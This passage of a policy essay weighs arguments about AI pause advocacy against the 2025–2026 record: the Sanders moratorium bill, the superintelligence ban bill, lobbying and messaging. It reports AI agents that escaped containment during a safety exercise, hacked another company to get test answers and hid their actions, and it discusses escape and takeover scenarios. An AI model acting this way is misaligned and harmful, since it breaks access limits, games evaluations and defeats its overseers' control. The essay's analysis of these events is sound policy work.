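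Soares acknowledges that both of them could explain the bill's failure by what they already believed, so it did not favor either view. He puts more weight on the advance praise for the book, which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had written without softening the message. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Well-known people they had only a slight connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept, but noted that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

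Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Famous people whom the pair emailed without an introduction rarely replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public. The praise still shows that some serious people outside the field will publicly endorse a blunt book about extinction. But a retired official risks much less by endorsing a book than a senator would by voting for a treaty.

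Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem plainly. A speaker can do this politely, admit that the listener may disagree and still cooperate on other matters. His example of failing to do it is someone who fears superintelligence but says only that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons. That person is making the same choice as the advocates whom Samin criticised. Soares also objects when people who think the danger is substantial ask others to care about it "even if" the chance is very small. One commenter liked the plain speaking but thought advocates shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so, because listeners may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares agreed that advocates should take account of what listeners believe, and said nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they do not.

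In May 2026 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the danger to a general audience on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). In response to the common charge that AI companies talk about extinction to generate hype, he argued that this would be a strange way to sell a technology, and that the companies' leaders were expressing these fears before they had anything to sell. MIRI is blunt about extinction, but Bourgon also talked about the abundance that a controllable superintelligence could bring and the power it would give to whoever controlled it.

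### Lawmakers who agree and do nothing

ControlAI takes the argument directly to lawmakers, so its success depends on what they do once they are convinced. Da Rui and Fournes imagine one of its experts giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament. She believes it but does nothing, because her constituents never write to her about AI and acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting. They say they saw this happen at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. If they are right, lawmakers may need to understand the danger before they will pass strong laws, as MIRI believes, but understanding it is not enough.

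Fournes calls ControlAI's public campaigning "shallower" than PauseAI's, though not as an insult. He means that persuading many people to sign a statement or subscribe to a newsletter is the visible part of campaigning, while PauseAI tries to produce volunteers who will persuade the people they know. He regards the groups as complementary, and PauseAI leaves most briefing and drafting to policy organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI. He also says that ControlAI's budget is about ten times that of PauseAI, which has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. He was appealing for funds when he drew these comparisons. In the same discussion, he conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public pressure.

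The numbers that campaigners report for their work with politicians don't necessarily show how many politicians believe that AI might kill everyone. PauseAI UK's open letter to Google DeepMind in August 2025 attracted 63 signatures from British politicians, and several of the MPs who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety. But the letter was about the company's broken commitments, so a politician could sign it without holding that belief. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag specifically on existential risk. That figure is more relevant, but it includes everyone who was briefed, whether or not they agreed.

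Politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse, so even a high rate of agreement among them would be weak evidence about a whole parliament. Samin had warned that politeness in a meeting proves little, and the MIRI employee at PauseCon also found the congressional staff hard to read. Lawmakers' later actions are better evidence. At the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Da Rui and Fournes understood him to mean restrictions on development that would apply once models pass certain levels of capability. The proposal is specific and Benifei has relevant influence, but it is still only a suggestion.

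### What studies of messages can show

Research on the public partly supports each side. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper co-written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that messages about existential risk have failed to produce sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. By contrast, it cites evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as disruption to jobs. This fits what the PauseAI organiser noticed while handing out flyers.

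A pilot study by Noah Wilson had a more hopeful result. After reading a three-minute article explaining superintelligence, 52 percent of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. A short explanation can evidently change people's views, at least briefly. The result doesn't show whether an article about jobs would have changed them more, and people who have just read a warning may guess which answer the researcher wants.

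Neither finding settles what campaigners should say, because people can be concerned about AI without supporting a stop to superintelligence. An experiment closer to Samin's question would randomly assign people to read about extinction, job losses or something unrelated. Months later, researchers would ask whether participants supported a ban on superintelligence, and whether they would still support it if the government had already protected their jobs.

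## The three reasons tested against later events

Samin's main reason is partly a prediction that governments will readily restrict AI for reasons other than extinction, and that advocates will then find it harder to get a law that stops anyone from building superintelligence. The best evidence for him would be if supporters of a law about jobs or deepfakes later refused to extend it because it had already solved their problem. It would count against him if a legislature widened such a law to cover dangerous training.

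### A moratorium with many purposes

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI.

Sanders justifies the Senate bill mostly by quoting other people. The first of its two lists of warnings covers ten people. Six of the entries are about machines replacing workers, one is about surveillance, and one is about the electricity that a data centre in Louisiana will use. Only the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a probability of extinction, a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes people out. The second list is of people who asked for regulation or a pause. It includes the signatories of the 2023 pause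 letter, which never mentioned extinction and was cited in the bill within three years. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the sponsors again cite the letter's request that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause.

The moratorium would stay in place until Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and met several other conditions. The laws would have to make the government review AI products before release, to ensure that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth. Under these laws, new data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would need local consent and union labour.

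Samin's complaint about advocates who hide their fear of extinction doesn't apply here, since the bill states that fear. But his complaint about insufficient laws still applies, because a company could keep training models in its existing data centres under the moratorium. The review that Congress would have to create applies before release, so it might miss a system that escaped during training or internal use. Limiting construction would probably slow AI down, but Samin called slowing AI a leaky proxy.

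The bill's terms for other countries are stricter. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Since those laws cover wages and the climate as well as safety, very few countries would probably qualify.

A bill can also mention extinction while the public hears other reasons for it. The Associated Press story that PBS carried, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), opened with safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Ocasio-Cortez began her statement in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) with sexual deepfakes and surveillance by immigration officers.

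### Leicht and his critic

Shortly after Sanders introduced the bill, Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because several private companies lead it, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a shortage of chips limits sudden jumps in ability. Samin would accept little of that. But Leicht also makes an argument about coalitions that resembles Samin's and doesn't depend on Leicht's optimism.

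He assumes that a pause could pass only with the votes of people who dislike AI for many different reasons, including jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction. Nearly all the other groups have bigger lobbies than the people worried about extinction, so negotiators who have to give something up will give up what matters for safety. Congress might pass the pause without the export ban, or restrict deployment but not what companies do internally. The hardest part is an enforceable international treaty, which could take years, while the politicians want something to campaign on before the next presidential primaries. They would pass the easier parts and promise to deal with the rest later.

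In that case, Leicht expects chips, money and talent to move abroad, where American voters and legislators have no say. A pause in one country could therefore be worse than none. He does not think the bill's export ban solves this, because supply chains can move over time and other countries already have their own chips.

A critic replied on LessWrong that Leicht had imagined a movement just strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence how Congress wrote it. The critic expected national security officials to resist a pause that bound only the United States, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. The critic also thought that if people worried about extinction had any influence, a second-best pause would more likely involve controls on the chips themselves. A commenter added that Sanders's bill already included the export controls Leicht expected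 to disappear.

Leicht answered that the critic's prediction would come true only if security officials were strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years, but too weak or uninterested to kill it. He also doubted that a movement able to win sixty senators would fail to win over the president. Export controls take a long time to set up, and voters who simply dislike AI don't require them.

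The critic then argued, perhaps more convincingly, that Congress will probably agree to as big a request as stopping AI only if many people already believe AI could replace humanity, and that those people would want the pause to be international. Leicht and the critic therefore disagree about what a pause would look like if Congress passed one. Leicht thinks it would very likely leave out the parts that matter for safety, and the critic thinks that's unlikely.

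Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. This gives some support to Leicht's argument, since people will evidently restrict the industry without first agreeing about extinction. It also supports the easier half of Samin's main reason, that governments adopt rules on AI for other purposes. But a limit on local construction is much less demanding than a national halt, and nobody has shown that any of these measures made a ban on superintelligence harder to pass.

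Leicht's conclusion goes further than Samin's argument. He accepts that a movement against AI will exist whatever he says, but wants people worried about extinction to keep their cause separate from it, because he thinks the association will damage the cause without giving them much control over the movement. Samin's argument doesn't imply that they should keep separate. He wanted campaigners to explain the risk of extinction more openly, and later accepted that they could use other worries to get a hearing. Leicht would begin with transparency and safety reporting, then build up independent auditing, then correct whatever failures the auditors find. His critic asked what he would do if the auditors found that only a worldwide pause could make the risk acceptable.

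### The bill aimed at superintelligence

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill much closer to what Samin had asked for. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a ban everywhere else. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years.

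The bill covers dangers that the moratorium would miss. It bans developing, possessing or funding the forbidden systems, and deploying them even inside a company. It also forbids any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

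That breadth makes the bill easy to attack. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen pointed out that one precursor is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and that the sponsors had said existing models can already automate it. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw products now on the market. That might trouble a senator deciding how to vote, even if it may not trouble someone who shares Samin's fears. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would forbid only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, and thinks it might attract Republicans. MIRI's fear that bargaining will weaken a bill about extinction therefore already has some basis, although a narrow ban on the most dangerous step could still do a lot of good.

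The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not advanced since, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Donald Trump will still be president, and he has resisted calls for more oversight.

Sanders went from a bill on data centres to one on superintelligence in under six months, and the earlier proposal did not obviously get in his way. By December he was making human survival a main part of his case (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). This does not refute Samin, because Congress never passed the moratorium, so nobody had to persuade its supporters to amend it, which was the step Samin worried about. Sanders had also raised extinction from the start, so nobody could accuse him of concealing it. His path fits neither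 side of the 2023 argument as well as it fits the position Samin reached after talking to policy people.

Other things also changed between March and September. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a newsletter from the week Sanders and Casar announced the ban, credits a surge of open talk about extinction to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned of the danger. Its author had begun to think that a ban might pass. Employees of leading AI companies also endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). These events don't show how much the moratorium helped.

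California, New York and Illinois have enacted the kind of law that Leicht wants to start with, requiring transparency or audits from large AI developers but not forbidding dangerous training. These laws may in time become a better test than a bill that never passed. Legislators could use what companies disclose to justify stricter rules, which would support the commenter who told Samin that flawed regulation was a starting point. Or the companies could cite their compliance as proof that a ban is unnecessary.

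The evidence so far cannot distinguish between these outcomes. California passed its law in 2025, and members of Congress still proposed a ban in 2026. But proposing a law is easier than passing one, and any amendment to California's law would have to come from the state's own legislature. A useful test would be a vote in one of the three states on forbidding dangerous training, with a record of whether legislators cited the existing law as a reason to go further or to stop.

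### Did the warnings start a race?

Samin's second reason was that talk of a dangerous technology may persuade governments to acquire it. Another LessWrong writer, who also supported a pause, made the case more bluntly in 2023. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first warned about powerful AI, most listeners concluded that nobody should build it, but a few decided they had better build it first. The writer traced the present race to those few, but still did not think the early warnings had done net harm, because they had also created the field of alignment research. The writer worried more about politicians, because governments can do more damage, and gave pause advocacy about even odds of doing more good than harm.

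One commenter was harsher about the early warnings, saying they had contributed directly to the founding and initial funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had been harmful overall. PauseAI's founder answered that it was too late to keep the secret, because ChatGPT had grown faster than any app before it, OpenAI was openly trying to build general AI, and investors had put in billions. Someone replied that governments could still pay less attention than they otherwise might. Another commenter thought governments' attention mattered little, because governments hadn't tried to train leading models and probably knew they could not keep up with the companies.

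Elon Musk is a reasonable example of what Samin described. In the findings of the moratorium bill, Sanders quotes Musk calling AI "far more dangerous than nukes" in 2018 and lists him among the pause letter's signers. Musk now leads xAI, which builds some of the models he warned about. His case shows that a person can fear AI and still want to build it, but the quotations do not show that anyone's warning gave him the idea. The same findings include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying they would support a pause or a slowdown if others did too. Competition would give them a reason to keep going even if nobody had campaigned.

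The most suggestive evidence about governments is a speech Trump gave at the United Nations in September 2026. Roll Call reported that he said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and added that the United States was well ahead of China. An official who had heard a warning about AI and remembered only that it was powerful might well talk like this. But Trump was talking about China, and by 2026 he had little need of campaigners to learn that AI was powerful.

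Neither Samin nor the other writer produced a budget request, an intelligence assessment or meeting minutes showing that officials relied on what campaigners had told them about AI's abilities. Such a document would help show that the warnings caused government investment. Timing is weak evidence because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the pause campaigns began the following spring, so governments encountered the product and the warnings within a few months of each other. If spending rose afterwards, either could have caused it, though the product reached far more people.

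The warnings have also led some politicians to seek cooperation with China rather than a race. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits, including a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. But according to Leicht, Democratic moderates attacked the data-centre moratorium within hours as "idiocy" and "China First". Even if pause campaigns do not cause investment, they give opponents a chance to argue that the country is in a race it must win.

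Samin also expected a warning shot to encourage both investment and regulation. A fair candidate came in July 2026, when over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Sanders cited the attack when he announced the ban, so it helped produce a proposal aimed at the right danger, which is more than Samin had expected by default. But Trump still gave his speech about winning in September. Politicians seem to have fitted the incident into what they already thought.

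### Hacking, three years on

Samin's remaining reason was that campaigners might say something any specialist would reject, as he thought PauseAI had done on its hacking page. In criticizing that page, he made two predictions that events can now test. The first was that better AI would help defenders find flaws more than it would help attackers. The second was that an AI far faster than people at finding and exploiting serious flaws could probably already escape and kill everyone.

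By December 2026, Curi was writing about increasing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Giella reported that fear of AI hackers was pushing lawmakers and regulators to act.

An increase in attacks, even by attackers who use AI, does not refute Samin. His claim was about how many flaws attackers and defenders each find, and attack counts don't measure that, because a flaw patched in time leads to no attack. Defenders could be gaining more overall even while careless ones lose badly. PauseAI's page raised the possibility that criminals would shut down the internet and society would collapse, and neither has happened.

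His other prediction has done less well. The agents in the July incident escaped and broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody died, but the agents may have lacked the ability Samin had in mind, which was to find serious flaws much faster than human experts. If they had that ability, the step from escaping to killing everyone is larger than he thought. That would favour the commenter who expected a slow takeoff, though a single escape by agents seeking the answers to a test is weak evidence about what a system with larger goals would do.

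A cybersecurity expert advising a politician in 2023 would have been right, so far, to dismiss the page's story of collapse. But within three years, AI agents did break out of a test and hack another company, so an expert who had dismissed that possibility too would have been wrong. Such experts know what criminals want and how defenders respond, but they had no particular advantage in predicting how quickly AI would improve. Campaigners who disagreed with them about that were not making an elementary mistake.

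This weakens expert opinion as a test of whether campaigners are right, but Samin was mostly worried about whether politicians would believe them. A politician who hears in 2023 that a group doesn't know what it is talking about will not come back in 2026 to reconsider. His advice that campaigners say how confident they are and point to people who know more is useful in either case. Sanders's office does not always follow it. In announcing the ban, it linked viruses created with AI to bioweapons that might kill tens of millions in a single sentence, which a legislator could easily ask a biologist about. Sanders was more careful on the Senate floor in December, when he said that the experts' fears might be misplaced and AI might turn out well. Giella reported that he asked for the ban anyway, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry".
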